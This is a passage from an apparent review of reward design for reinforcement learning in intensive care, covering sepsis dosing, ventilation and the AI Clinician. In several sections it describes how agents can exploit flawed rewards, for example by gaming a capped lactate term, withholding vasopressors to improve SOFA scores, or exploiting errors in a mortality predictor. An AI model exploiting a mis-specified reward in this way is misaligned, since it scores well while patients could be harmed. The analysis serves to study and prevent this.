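Booth and colleagues note that earlier research found the same short-sighted habit in non-experts who trained an agent by giving it feedback. The game has since become a test case for tools meant to help designers, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* had 11 practitioners choose between rewards for a modified version of it. An earlier paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), studied a way around the difficulty of writing one reward for many layouts. Its participants designed rewards once while seeing each grid separately and once while seeing all the grids together.

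### People without training did about as well with rewards as with goals

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people without technical training can write a reward. The study recruited participants online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. They watched a video of a robot or self-driving car doing a task, such as moving a suitcase or stacking blocks, then specified that behaviour in two ways. For a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking certain actions while certain facts were true, for example 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

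The researchers expected goals to be easier to get right. They ran three studies, and the table shows how often people made mistakes.

| Study | Participants | Answers of each kind | Wrong goals | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 82% | 53% |
| Videos that highlighted facts becoming false | 5 | 15 | 27% | 33% |
| Suitcase task only, points for facts without actions | 15 | 15 | 33% | 33% |

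Most of the wrong goals in the main study included something that was true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. The videos in the second study made this mistake easier to avoid, and the advantage of rewards disappeared. But with five participants, a single answer accounts for the difference between 27 and 33 percent. Together, the studies give no sign that people specify goals more accurately than rewards, but they are too small to show that people specify both equally accurately.

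Writing rewards took more effort than writing goals. In the main study, people needed 149 seconds on average to write a reward and 82 seconds to write a goal. They rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and most found goals easier and more intuitive. In a separate study, another 15 people saw a finished goal or reward and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93 percent of the time with goals and 91 percent with rewards.

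It is a coincidence that 53 percent of rewards were wrong in both this study and Hungry Thirsty. Rani and colleagues used tasks with six or seven facts and no element of chance, and they showed people the exact behaviour to reproduce, whereas participants in Hungry Thirsty had to find rewards that would work for every placement of food and water. Rani and colleagues also point out that their agents could not get stuck in loops, which rules out P25's mistake. Their results are therefore encouraging about people's ability to describe a short task in points, but they don't show whether people can foresee what an agent will do when it can collect the same reward repeatedly.

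### When the designer has the wrong picture of the task

P25 knew the rules of the game but misjudged what an agent would do with the reward. A designer can also be wrong about the task itself, even while correctly predicting how the agent would behave in the task they imagine. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses the term "expectation mismatch" for the difference between what the designer believes about the robot's situation and what that situation actually is.

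A designer's goals can be described as a set of expectations about how often the robot should be in certain states. For example, it should never enter a forbidden state and should reach a goal state at least sometimes. In this model, the designer accepts a reward if every policy they think it could produce meets all the expectations in the task they imagine. The reward is mis-specified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real task breaks at least one expectation. A reward can meet both conditions, so a careful designer may see nothing wrong with a mis-specified reward.

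Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the supervisor mistakes each for the other. Any reward that the supervisor would accept therefore makes the robot press the unsafe switch. They use this example to prove that sometimes no single reward works in both the task the supervisor imagines and the real one. They conclude that it can be a mistake to look for the designer's one "true" reward, as methods such as inverse reward design do.

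The example depends on the supervisor having to reward pressing a switch. Rewards in this framework belong to actions taken in states, and the robot can't act after it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can't reward reaching the safe state. If the supervisor could, the robot would learn which switch led there and the confusion would do no harm. Knox makes a similar point with a robot that has to reach a goal on a grid. Penalizing every move that doesn't lead towards the goal works only if the designer knows the right moves and the goal doesn't move. A penalty of 1 for every step until the robot arrives doesn't require that knowledge, and the total is easy to interpret as the time taken.

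Designers who reward outcomes avoid errors about how to reach them, but can still leave things out. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people may not mention a state that they wrongly think is impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table. In their method, the robot works out which states the designer's reward would always or never lead to in the task as the designer imagines it, then asks about those that get in the way of a plan in the real task. On five kinds of small grid, the robot asked between about 1 and 14 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asked no questions, broke about one to six expectations on average. A program, rather than people, answered the questions. The method also assumes that the robot already knows the designer's mistaken picture of the task, which would be hard to arrange on a hospital ward.

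### Whether clinicians would do better

A clinician may know far more about the outcomes that matter than anyone in these studies, but could still make both kinds of mistake. For example, a physiotherapist might rate each hour of a 40-hour rehabilitation programme, giving 0.3 for resting comfortably, −1 for painful exercise and 1 for walking unaided. If the patient needs 30 hours of exercise before walking, the exercise programme totals −30 + 10 = −20, while resting throughout totals 12, so the best policy is to rest throughout. The ratings describe each hour fairly, but the return covers only the 40 hours and omits the years of walking that the physiotherapist knows would follow.

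The second kind of mistake is likely when clinicians imagine the agent as a colleague. No competent doctor would stop ordering blood tests to avoid seeing bad results, so a clinician might not think to forbid it. An engineer is more likely to foresee that behaviour but may not know which tests a patient can safely go without. Clinicians and engineers should do better working together, although the engineer's training doesn't guarantee a good reward function, since over half of the people with such training failed at Hungry Thirsty.

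None of these studies tested clinicians, and little research seems to have done so. In the closest example, *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (2023), Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues trained a system to classify images of skin lesions using a table of rewards and penalties that three dermatologists had agreed on. Missing a melanoma, the deadliest of the common skin cancers, carried a heavier penalty than other errors. The system detected 79.5 percent of melanomas, compared with 61.4 percent for a model trained in the ordinary way on the same images.

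Barata and colleagues then asked 12 dermatologists for reward tables covering decisions such as whether to remove a lesion, and 10 gave complete answers. The same 10 also stated their preferences as thresholds for how likely cancer had to be before they would act. In a test with 307 lesions that needed treatment, the system trained on the median rewards mismanaged 13.4 percent, while one that used the median thresholds mismanaged 5.2 percent. The rewards may have captured the doctors' preferences less well, or the system may have learned less well from them. The reward-trained system did better in a test on patients with many moles, where it would have removed 34 of 55 early melanomas, compared with 14 for the threshold system.

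This shows that doctors can supply useful numbers, but the task suits the way people naturally write rewards. A decision about one mole does not affect the next image, so a doctor can rate each decision separately without creating a trap like P25's. Treatment over days or weeks is different, because each dose affects the patient's later condition. Barata and colleagues also did not test whether each doctor's table produced the decisions the doctor intended.

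Clinicians have also supplied numbers for longer treatments. They set the sepsis reward weights in *medDreamer* (2025), a system that learns to treat sepsis and manage ventilators from hospital records. *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation* proposes that clinicians and patients define the reward together from the patient's own aims. Involving them makes the reward more likely to cover the right outcomes, but someone still has to check the policy it produces. Zhao asks researchers to make each stakeholder's statement traceable to a term in the reward and then to the agent's behaviour.

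The Hungry Thirsty study would be hard to repeat with clinicians and real treatments. Booth and colleagues could count the failures because the game has a known measure of success, and they warn that their method would not readily apply where such a measure is hard to specify. A simulated patient would provide such a measure, but only after somebody had decided how to score the patient's health.

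## Rewards for treating sepsis and ventilating patients in intensive care

Researchers who train agents on hospital records must also decide how to score a patient's health. Zhao notes that sepsis is a recurring test case because treatment takes many decisions, the outcomes matter and large sets of records exist. Sepsis often lowers blood pressure enough to damage organs. Doctors try to restore the pressure with intravenous fluids, which increase blood volume, and with vasopressors. Too little of either can deprive the organs of oxygen, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can harm the heart. Doctors have not agreed on when to give each or how much.

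### The AI Clinician and its reward

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained the AI Clinician, the best-known system for choosing doses of fluid and vasopressor in sepsis, which makes a recommendation for each four-hour period (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt it from the published code and described it in detail in *Trajectory Inspection* (2020).

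The system summarises a patient's condition with 47 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and blood test results, and sorts it into one of 750 states. Each of its 25 actions combines one of five fluid options (none or one of four dose ranges) with one of five vasopressor options, divided the same way. From the records, the researchers estimated how likely a patient in each state was to move to each other state after each action. They then calculated the policy with the highest expected return. The reward is the survival reward described earlier, which is +100 at the end if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

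Komorowski and colleagues reported that the system's choices had, on average, a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors' choices. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations. Both results come from past records, and the system did not influence any patient's treatment.

The reward is close to what most patients want. Riachi and colleagues consider such two-valued rewards simpler and less prone to mis-specification than rewards based on clinical scores. But this reward does not reflect how well a survivor recovers, how much pain a patient feels, or whether the patient would prefer comfort to further treatment. It counts a patient who dies on day 91 as a success and subtracts the full 100 points for deaths that no dose of fluid or vasopressor could have prevented.

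The 90-day limit is open to dispute. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should be rewarded or penalised only for outcomes it can influence. If a patient dies 60 days after leaving intensive care, the agent may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. Their survival reward instead depends on whether the patient leaves intensive care alive. This avoids the problem, but it counts a patient who dies on an ordinary ward the next day as a success.

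Discounting adds preferences that the designer may not have intended. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used the same ±100 reward with a discount factor of 0.95, on stays that averaged 13 steps. Survival is worth about 51 points if the stay ends after 13 steps and about 74 if it ends after 6, so the agent gains more by shortening a successful stay, and it loses less by postponing a death. Shorter stays and later deaths may both be good, but the designer has to calculate these values to know how heavily the reward favours them.

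### Rewards based on organ failure and lactate

A reward that comes only at the end of a stay slows learning and, according to Riachi and colleagues, makes estimates of a policy's value less reliable. Many designers therefore reward changes in the patient's condition during the stay. They have not agreed on which changes to reward, and *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) described "significant ambiguity" about the best choice.

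One widely used formula comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017). It combines two measures. The SOFA score grades the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, so the total runs from 0 to 24 and higher is worse. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The reward at each step is

r = C₀ × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] + C₁ × (change in SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(change in lactate)

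The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. At the end of the stay, the agent gets +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) gives the weights as C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2.

Under these weights, a lactate rise of 1 millimole per litre lowers the reward by 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52, while a rise of one SOFA point lowers it by 0.125. The lactate rise is therefore penalised as much as a rise of about 12 SOFA points, which is half the scale and enough for all six organ systems to get two grades worse. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar formula with different weights, and the table compares the two.

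| Change | 2017 formula | 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA rises by 1 | −0.125 | −1 |
| SOFA rises by 12 | −1.5 | −12 |
| Lactate rises by 1 | −1.52 | −1.52 |
| Lactate rises by 8 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Patient dies instead of surviving | −30 | −50 |

A lactate rise of 1 counts as much as about 12 SOFA points under one formula and 1.5 under the other, so the two cannot reflect the same medical judgement. The 2022 formula also subtracts a tenth of the current SOFA score at every step, which gives organ failure somewhat more weight.

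The designers used tanh to limit the effect of the largest changes in lactate, which were far bigger than the average change. As a result, a rise of 8 lowers the reward by only about a third more than a rise of 1. The cap also creates a loophole like the one that sent the bicycle in circles. Suppose lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump subtracts 2.00 points and the recovery adds 4 × 1.52 = 6.09, so the agent gains about 4 points although the patient's lactate is back where it started. An agent probably can't control lactate well enough with fluids and vasopressors to exploit this. But the reward can still give a higher score to a patient whose lactate rises and recovers than to one who stays healthy throughout. Riachi and colleagues note that the formula does not have the form that Ng and colleagues proved safe.

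The formula also falls short of its designers' stated aim of penalising high SOFA scores as well as rising ones. The agent receives the same penalty, 0.025 per step, whether a patient's score stays at 20 or at 2. It receives no penalty when lactate stays high.

Doctors designed SOFA to describe patients, which causes problems when it is used as a reward. *TECM* (2025) points out that platelet counts of 102 and 149 both score 1 for blood clotting, while a count of 99 scores 2. An agent loses a point when the count falls from 149 to 102 to 99, but only for the last step. *TECM* fixes this by smoothing the steps. A harder problem is that SOFA partly measures treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the cardiovascular part depends on the vasopressor dose. In the standard score, low blood pressure without drugs earns 1 point and a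 high dose of vasopressor earns 4. An agent could therefore improve the score by stopping the drug, even if the patient's blood pressure then fell.

### Rewards based on predicted risk of death

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided setting weights by hand. They trained a neural network to predict a patient's risk of death, p, from the current measurements. They then converted the risk into log-odds, L = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at a risk of 50 percent and falls as the risk falls. The reward at each step is the drop in log-odds. Without discounting, the rewards over n steps add up to

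(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (Lₙ₋₁ − Lₙ) = L₀ − Lₙ

Everything between the first and last predictions cancels, much as the potentials did in Ng and colleagues' formula. Their formula, however, adds potentials to a reward that already states the goal. Here nothing else states the goal, so the agent's whole task is to finish with the lowest predicted risk. Whether the patient lives affects the reward only through what the network learned from earlier patients. (Peng and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which also gives a little weight to the predictions along the way.)

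The agent is rewarded for lowering the predicted risk of death, so it can exploit any mistake in the prediction. The network was right in 73.1 percent of test cases. The recorded measurements included the vasopressor dose, which is higher for sicker patients. If the network learned to associate high doses with danger, the agent could lower the predicted risk by withholding the drug. Peng and colleagues also used this reward to evaluate their policies. The best policy scored 5.72, compared with 3.76 for the doctors. This means that its estimated reduction in predicted risk was larger, but not necessarily that it would lead to fewer deaths.

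A reward based on the log-odds of death can favour the treatment with more deaths, even if every prediction is correct. Suppose treatment A always brings the risk of death to 15 percent, while treatment B brings it to 1 percent for half of patients and 50 percent for the rest. Of every 100 patients, 15 die with A and about 25 with B. But the average log-odds are −1.7 with A and −2.3 with B, so the reward favours B. Peng and colleagues chose log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a small range, a reason that concerns learning rather than what patients want.

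### Sicker patients get more treatment

Hospital records can mislead an agent even when its reward is correct, because the sickest patients get the strongest treatments. This is called confounding, which means that a third factor, here the severity of the illness, affects both the treatment and the outcome. The table shows an invented example in which a drug helps everyone.

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
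|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Given the same reward for survival, an agent will learn to give the drug if it can tell how ill each patient is, and to withhold it if it cannot. Measuring severity only partly solves this problem because, as Zhao observes, the records do not fully capture why doctors treat the sickest patients differently.

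Gottesman and colleagues found that policies trained on sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Most of these patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had no data on similar patients who went untreated, so it favoured an approach doctors had rarely or never tried. A more carefully written reward for survival could not have supplied the missing data.

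In another experiment, the researchers let an agent decide only when to intubate patients (put a tube into the windpipe for a ventilator). It intubated noticeably more often than doctors did. The agent had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could give. When they added fluids and vasopressors to its options, it no longer intubated more often than doctors.

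### Why giving no drugs seemed better than the doctors' care

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) began their critique of the AI Clinician with an odd result in the original paper. A policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors had outscored the doctors in most of the 500 repetitions of the analysis.

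The explanation lies in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would do from data collected under another policy. The usual method, importance sampling, gives the most weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy recommends, and little or none to the others. Only patients who received no drugs therefore count towards the no-drug policy's score. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that these were the healthiest patients, so the policy's score cannot be compared with the doctors'.

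Jeter and colleagues suspected that the AI Clinician owed its high score to the same effect. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but is left out of the score of any policy that would have treated the patient differently. Komorowski and colleagues replied that their system gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so it cannot be benefiting from untreated patients. This answers the specific criticism, but a policy can benefit from a lucky selection of patients in other ways.

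The selection can also be very small. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report that 3,855 patients provided only as much information about one sepsis policy as a few dozen would. As a rough illustration, if doctors agree with a policy on 70 percent of decisions and each stay has 13 decisions, they agree throughout for only 0.7¹³, or about 1 percent, of patients, which is about 37 of the 3,855.

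The puzzling score therefore came from a fault in the evaluation, since the no-drug policy did well under the same ±100 reward as every other policy. Jeter and colleagues also criticised the reward. They rebuilt the system with one-hour steps and patients who had all received both drugs. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours when mean blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg. They argued that without a short-term reward for maintaining blood pressure, the system could not learn how the drugs affect it.

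In reply, Komorowski and colleagues objected to drawing conclusions from one patient and a different model. They also defended the reward, pointing out that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had sometimes worsened survival. The 2019 guidelines, which Komorowski co-wrote, warn that rewarding only blood pressure could lead an agent to give harmfully high doses of vasopressor.

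The defence of the reward seems right. The AI Clinician represents a drug's effects through its estimates of how patients move between states, and the reward only determines which outcomes count as good. If the estimates fail to show that vasopressors raise blood pressure, a reward for higher blood pressure will not correct them.

### A recovering patient and a dying one

Ji and colleagues found evidence that those estimates were poor. They looked for patients for whom the rebuilt AI Clinician recommended unusually aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. They compared its simulated course for each patient with the actual medical notes, a method they call trajectory inspection.

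One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors were using drugs to remove excess fluid. For patients in her state, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The system recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs.

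The recommendation rested on six cases. Patients had been in her state 632 times in the training data, and doctors had chosen the aggressive treatment only six times. All six patients survived, while 13 of the 161 who received the usual treatment died. The system compared a death rate of 0 with one of 8 percent without accounting for the size of the groups. Even if the aggressive treatment made no difference, all six patients would survive about 60 percent of the time.

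Komorowski and colleagues had written that the system chose among decisions doctors made relatively often. In over two thirds of the states, at least 5 percent of patients had received the recommended treatment. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states where doctors had made the recommended choice least often, which cover about a quarter of the training data. Doctors had made that choice only 1.5 percent of the time on average. They usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the system recommended one in 87. The remedy is to restrict the agent's choices. Peng and colleagues, for example, excluded any action that doctors had taken less than 1 percent of the time with similar patients.

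Patients in the simulated courses also often left intensive care while still on vasopressors, which doctors would not normally allow. This happened in 52.8 percent of simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, compared with 4.9 percent in the training data. Ji and colleagues suggest two causes, both in how the data were processed. Each four-hour period records only the highest dose, so a patient who needed the drug briefly and then stabilised seems to have left while taking it. Stays longer than 20 periods also end abruptly in the data, with the patient's eventual survival or death attached to the last period, so a patient in the middle of critical treatment looks like one who has just been discharged.

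The second cause is partly a data problem and partly a reward problem. The reward of +100 or −100 is correct but arrives at the wrong time, so in the model any stay might end soon. Komorowski and colleagues had checked the length of simulated stays, which averaged 14.51 periods against 14.42 in the data. Ji and colleagues showed that the averages could agree even though far too many simulated stays were very short.

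The other patient Ji and colleagues describe had advanced lung cancer. In reality, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care 12 days after the recorded period, and he died soon afterwards. In all five simulated courses, he survived at least 90 days on limited fluids and vasopressors, which could not have treated the cancer. This was partly because the state did not include his cancer. But Ji and colleagues also suspected a problem with the reward that better data would not fix, because the doctors may already have been aiming for comfort while the system was rewarded for survival. The original researchers had tried to exclude such patients, but their filter covered only those who died within 24 hours of the end of the recorded period.

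### How much the policy changes with the reward

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues tested how much a sepsis policy depends on its designers' choices. They started with a short-term reward like Peng and colleagues', based on changes in the predicted risk of death, and compared it with long-term rewards based on how long patients lived and, for those who survived a year, the SOFA score at the end of the stay. The agent chose high doses of fluid more often under every long-term reward. With one of them, it chose the highest dose range 40 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent under the short-term reward and 10 percent for doctors.

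The long-term reward may itself have been wrong. As printed, it is

U = log(1 + (24 − Y)/C) for a patient who lives at least a year
U = log(1 + H/8,760) for a patient who does not

where Y is the final SOFA score, H is the number of hours survived and C adjusts the importance of SOFA. The agent that chose so much fluid had C set to 100. A patient who survives the year with no organ failure at all then scores log(1.24) = 0.22, while one who dies after six months scores log(1.5) = 0.41. The reward therefore ranks the death above the recovery. The formula may be a misprint, since Lu and colleagues say that a large C makes survival time all that matters. If they trained the agent on it, though, that policy shows the effect of a mis-specified reward more than of a long-term one.

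The comparison has other weaknesses. Lu and colleagues trained the agents with long-term rewards for 15,000 steps instead of 100,000, and they used a different measure to pick the best of five runs. The results also varied more between runs, which suggests the agents had trouble learning.

Other choices changed the policy at least as much. When the state left out the patient's past treatment, the agent recommended a vasopressor at every step. Lu and colleagues explain that the harm from too much treatment builds up over time, so an agent that cannot see earlier doses underestimates it. With everything else the same, changing the random numbers used to start training produced policies that gave no vasopressor in anywhere from 27 to 48 percent of steps, compared with 84 percent for doctors. These runs had similar estimated values, so the evaluation gave little reason to prefer one to another.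 A researcher who changes a reward and gets a different policy should therefore check whether retraining with the old reward changes the policy just as much.

### Penalising dangerous doses

Some of the original researchers later worked with safety engineers to revise the AI Clinician's reward. Two members of the team wrote in a University of York blog post, *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), that the safety review found no fixed rule stopped the system from making obviously dangerous decisions. The best dose for a given patient is often unclear, but giving more fluid to a patient who already has far too much is harmful.

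In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four such hazards with the help of doctors. Each is an extreme overdose or underdose of fluid or vasopressor. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid the patient has.

| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | How often doctors made it |
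|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

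They subtracted 30 points from the reward for every such decision in the training records and retrained the system. They had chosen 30 by trial and error. The next table compares the results across all 984,269 data points.

| | Doctors | Original system | Retrained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous decisions | 21,489 | 20,079 | 18,929 |
| Share of all decisions | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Estimated value | 0 | 99.5 | 90 |

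(The doctors' decisions in the first table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total, so one of the figures may be wrong.)

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained system made 12 percent fewer dangerous decisions than doctors. About half of that improvement was there before they added a penalty to the reward. The penalty reduced the number of dangerous decisions by about 6 percent, from 20,079 to 18,929.

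The size of the penalty may help explain this. The rewards for survival and death differ by 200 points, so a penalty of 30 equals a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival. If the system estimates that a dangerous dose will raise the chance of survival by more than that, the dose still earns more reward. Estimates based on six patients can easily be wrong by that much.

The hazards are also imperfect proxies for harm. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and they may have had good reasons. Some patients were near the end of life, and others needed high blood pressure because of bleeding around the brain. The reward penalises all these decisions equally. Festor and colleagues acknowledge the problem but did not test whether patients did worse after decisions they had classed as dangerous.

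The estimated values are hard to interpret. The retrained system's 90 includes the new penalties, so it would probably be lower than the original system's 99.5 even if patients did equally well under both. The values also can't be read as survival rates. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died under the original system. The doctors' 0 would mean that half of their patients died, but the actual death rate in the AI Clinician's data was 22.5 percent.

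A later test contradicts the finding that the original system was safer than doctors. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the AI Clinician on newer records and applied safety rules derived from Festor and colleagues' hazards. It recommended extreme overdoses in 2.34 percent of decisions, compared with 0.19 percent for doctors and 0.14 percent for their own system, which is based on a language model. Their system's reward combines survival, the formula with SOFA and lactate, and a penalty for breaking treatment guidelines. But most of the gain in safety came from training on examples, which reduced dangerous doses of both kinds from 2.75 to 0.51 percent. Reinforcement learning with this reward then reduced them to 0.22 percent.

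### Rewards for ventilators

A patient on a ventilator should come off it as soon as possible, but if doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (2017) trained an early policy for this decision and called for a "more principled approach" to designing the reward, such as inferring it from doctors' behaviour. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High Confidence Policy Evaluation* (2019) uses a weighted sum of penalties for time on the ventilator, each reintubation and abnormal vital signs. Choosing the weights means deciding how many extra hours on the ventilator are as bad as one reintubation.

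Other designers reward the patient's condition while the ventilator is running. *medDreamer* rewards keeping oxygen saturation and mean blood pressure within acceptable ranges and adds a reward for survival at the end. Xu and colleagues warn that rewards for staying stable can encourage an agent to keep a patient safe but not improving, since every further step earns more reward. Their evidence is indirect because they scored reward functions on past stays and did not observe an agent delaying a discharge.

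Rewarding changes in a patient's condition avoids this incentive. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates rewards during a stay by dividing the change in a modified APACHE II score, which measures how ill a patient is, by the score's full range. The reward is zero if the score stays the same. Before any discounting or further weighting, these rewards can add up to no more than 1 over a whole stay. The final reward is +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 if not.

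Clinical trials often measure success in ventilator-free days, usually 28 minus the number of days on the ventilator. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) uses this measure as a reward. If a patient needs the breathing tube again, only the days before reintubation count, which discourages removing the tube too early. Some trials give a score of zero to any patient who dies within the 28 days. The paper's reward instead counts the days between coming off the ventilator and death, to distinguish patients who die after coming off the ventilator from those who die while still on it.

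With this choice, a death can score higher than a recovery. A patient who comes off the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 20 scores 15, while one who needs the ventilator for 20 days and then recovers scores 8. The distinction may be useful to researchers comparing treatments, but an agent that maximises this measure would favour the first outcome unless other parts of the reward outweighed it.

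The designers also apply the measure at every time step, to balance it against another reward. If the full figure counted once for each day on the ventilator, 5 days would earn 5 × 23 = 115 and 14 days would earn 14 × 14 = 196, so the longer ventilation would earn more. A separate time penalty works against this, but the designers would have to check that it was large enough.

### Survival alone against denser rewards

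Xu and colleagues compared several rewards for sepsis treatment, ventilation and dialysis, which filters the blood when the kidneys fail. One gave only +100 for survival or −100 for death in intensive care. Another depended only on changes in the patient's condition, and a third combined the two. Their own method, medR, uses a language model to choose important measurements and write code that scores how close they are to normal. The reward is the change in this score minus a penalty for the dose, so an agent gains nothing by giving more treatment than necessary. The score also counts for less as time passes, which encourages early improvement.

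The table shows the estimated return of each policy, with higher numbers better. The medR row is for the version that used GPT-4.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained on survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on the patient's condition only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Trained on both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| Trained with medR | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

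The policy trained on the survival-only reward had the lowest return of all the trained policies in sepsis and ventilation. In dialysis it did about as well as medR, but the estimates there are too uncertain to distinguish the methods. Xu and colleagues' explanation for the poor results is that a strong patient may survive bad treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. An agent that learns only from survival therefore has difficulty telling good decisions from luck.

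Xu and colleagues compared the policies on one scale by scoring them all with a reward function written by DeepSeek-R1, another language model, which they had not used for training. They estimated the returns from past records by weighted importance sampling, a version of the method that made the no-drug policy look so good. These returns do not measure survival, so a policy trained only on survival would score badly if it kept patients alive in ways that DeepSeek-R1's function did not reward. The low returns are consistent with the view that survival alone is too sparse a signal to learn from, but they don't show that more patients would die.

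## Learning the reward from demonstrations and comparisons

The two sepsis formulas that combine SOFA and lactate give them very different weights, and neither set has an obvious medical justification. Researchers have tried three ways to avoid picking these weights by hand. They infer the reward from what experts do, fit it to people's judgements of which outcome is better, or treat a hand-written reward as incomplete evidence of the goal. All three depend on assumptions about people, and the resulting reward can be wrong if those assumptions are false.

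### Inferring a reward from what experts do

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from records of experts, who are assumed to act well. A common version begins with a list of outcomes that might matter and a guess at their weights. The algorithm finds the best policy for those weights and calculates how likely the recorded actions would be if the experts used the same weights. It then changes the weights and repeats the calculation, favouring weights that make the recorded actions more likely.

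The calculation needs a rule for how the expert chooses actions. A typical rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter α sets how reliably the expert picks the best action. At α = 0 the expert chooses at random, and at a very high α the expert almost always chooses the best action.

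Even perfect records of optimal decisions are usually consistent with many different rewards. Suppose a doctor keeps patients on a ventilator for two extra days because this cuts the risk of reintubation from 25 to 5 percent. The choice makes sense if one reintubation is worse than 10 days on the ventilator, since 2/0.20 = 10. A reward that treats one reintubation as equal to either 11 or 1,000 ventilator days would therefore fit this behaviour. But if another patient needs 20 extra days for the same reduction in risk, the break-even value is 100 days, so an agent using the value of 11 would remove the tube, while one using 1,000 would leave it in.

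Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this ambiguity for the most common models of how an expert chooses actions. They point out that it may not matter to a designer who only wants to imitate the expert, since any reward that reproduces the behaviour will do, but it matters much more to one who wants to know what the expert values. Ng and colleagues showed in their work on shaping that adding a potential-based term to a reward never changes the best policy. Someone observing that policy therefore cannot tell whether the reward included the term.

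### Seven weights for ventilation and sedation

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, tried to infer what intensive care doctors value when they take patients off ventilators and choose doses of the sedative propofol. They took a seven-term reward formula based on one hospital's guidelines and learned only its weights. The terms include stable vital signs, sudden changes in those signs, and time on and off the ventilator.

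The records covered 707 hospital admissions, divided into ten-minute steps. The researchers left out patients who died in hospital or spent less than a day on the ventilator. They used 566 admissions for training and tested how often the resulting policy matched the doctors' decisions in the other 141.

| Weights | Ventilator decision | Sedative dose | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
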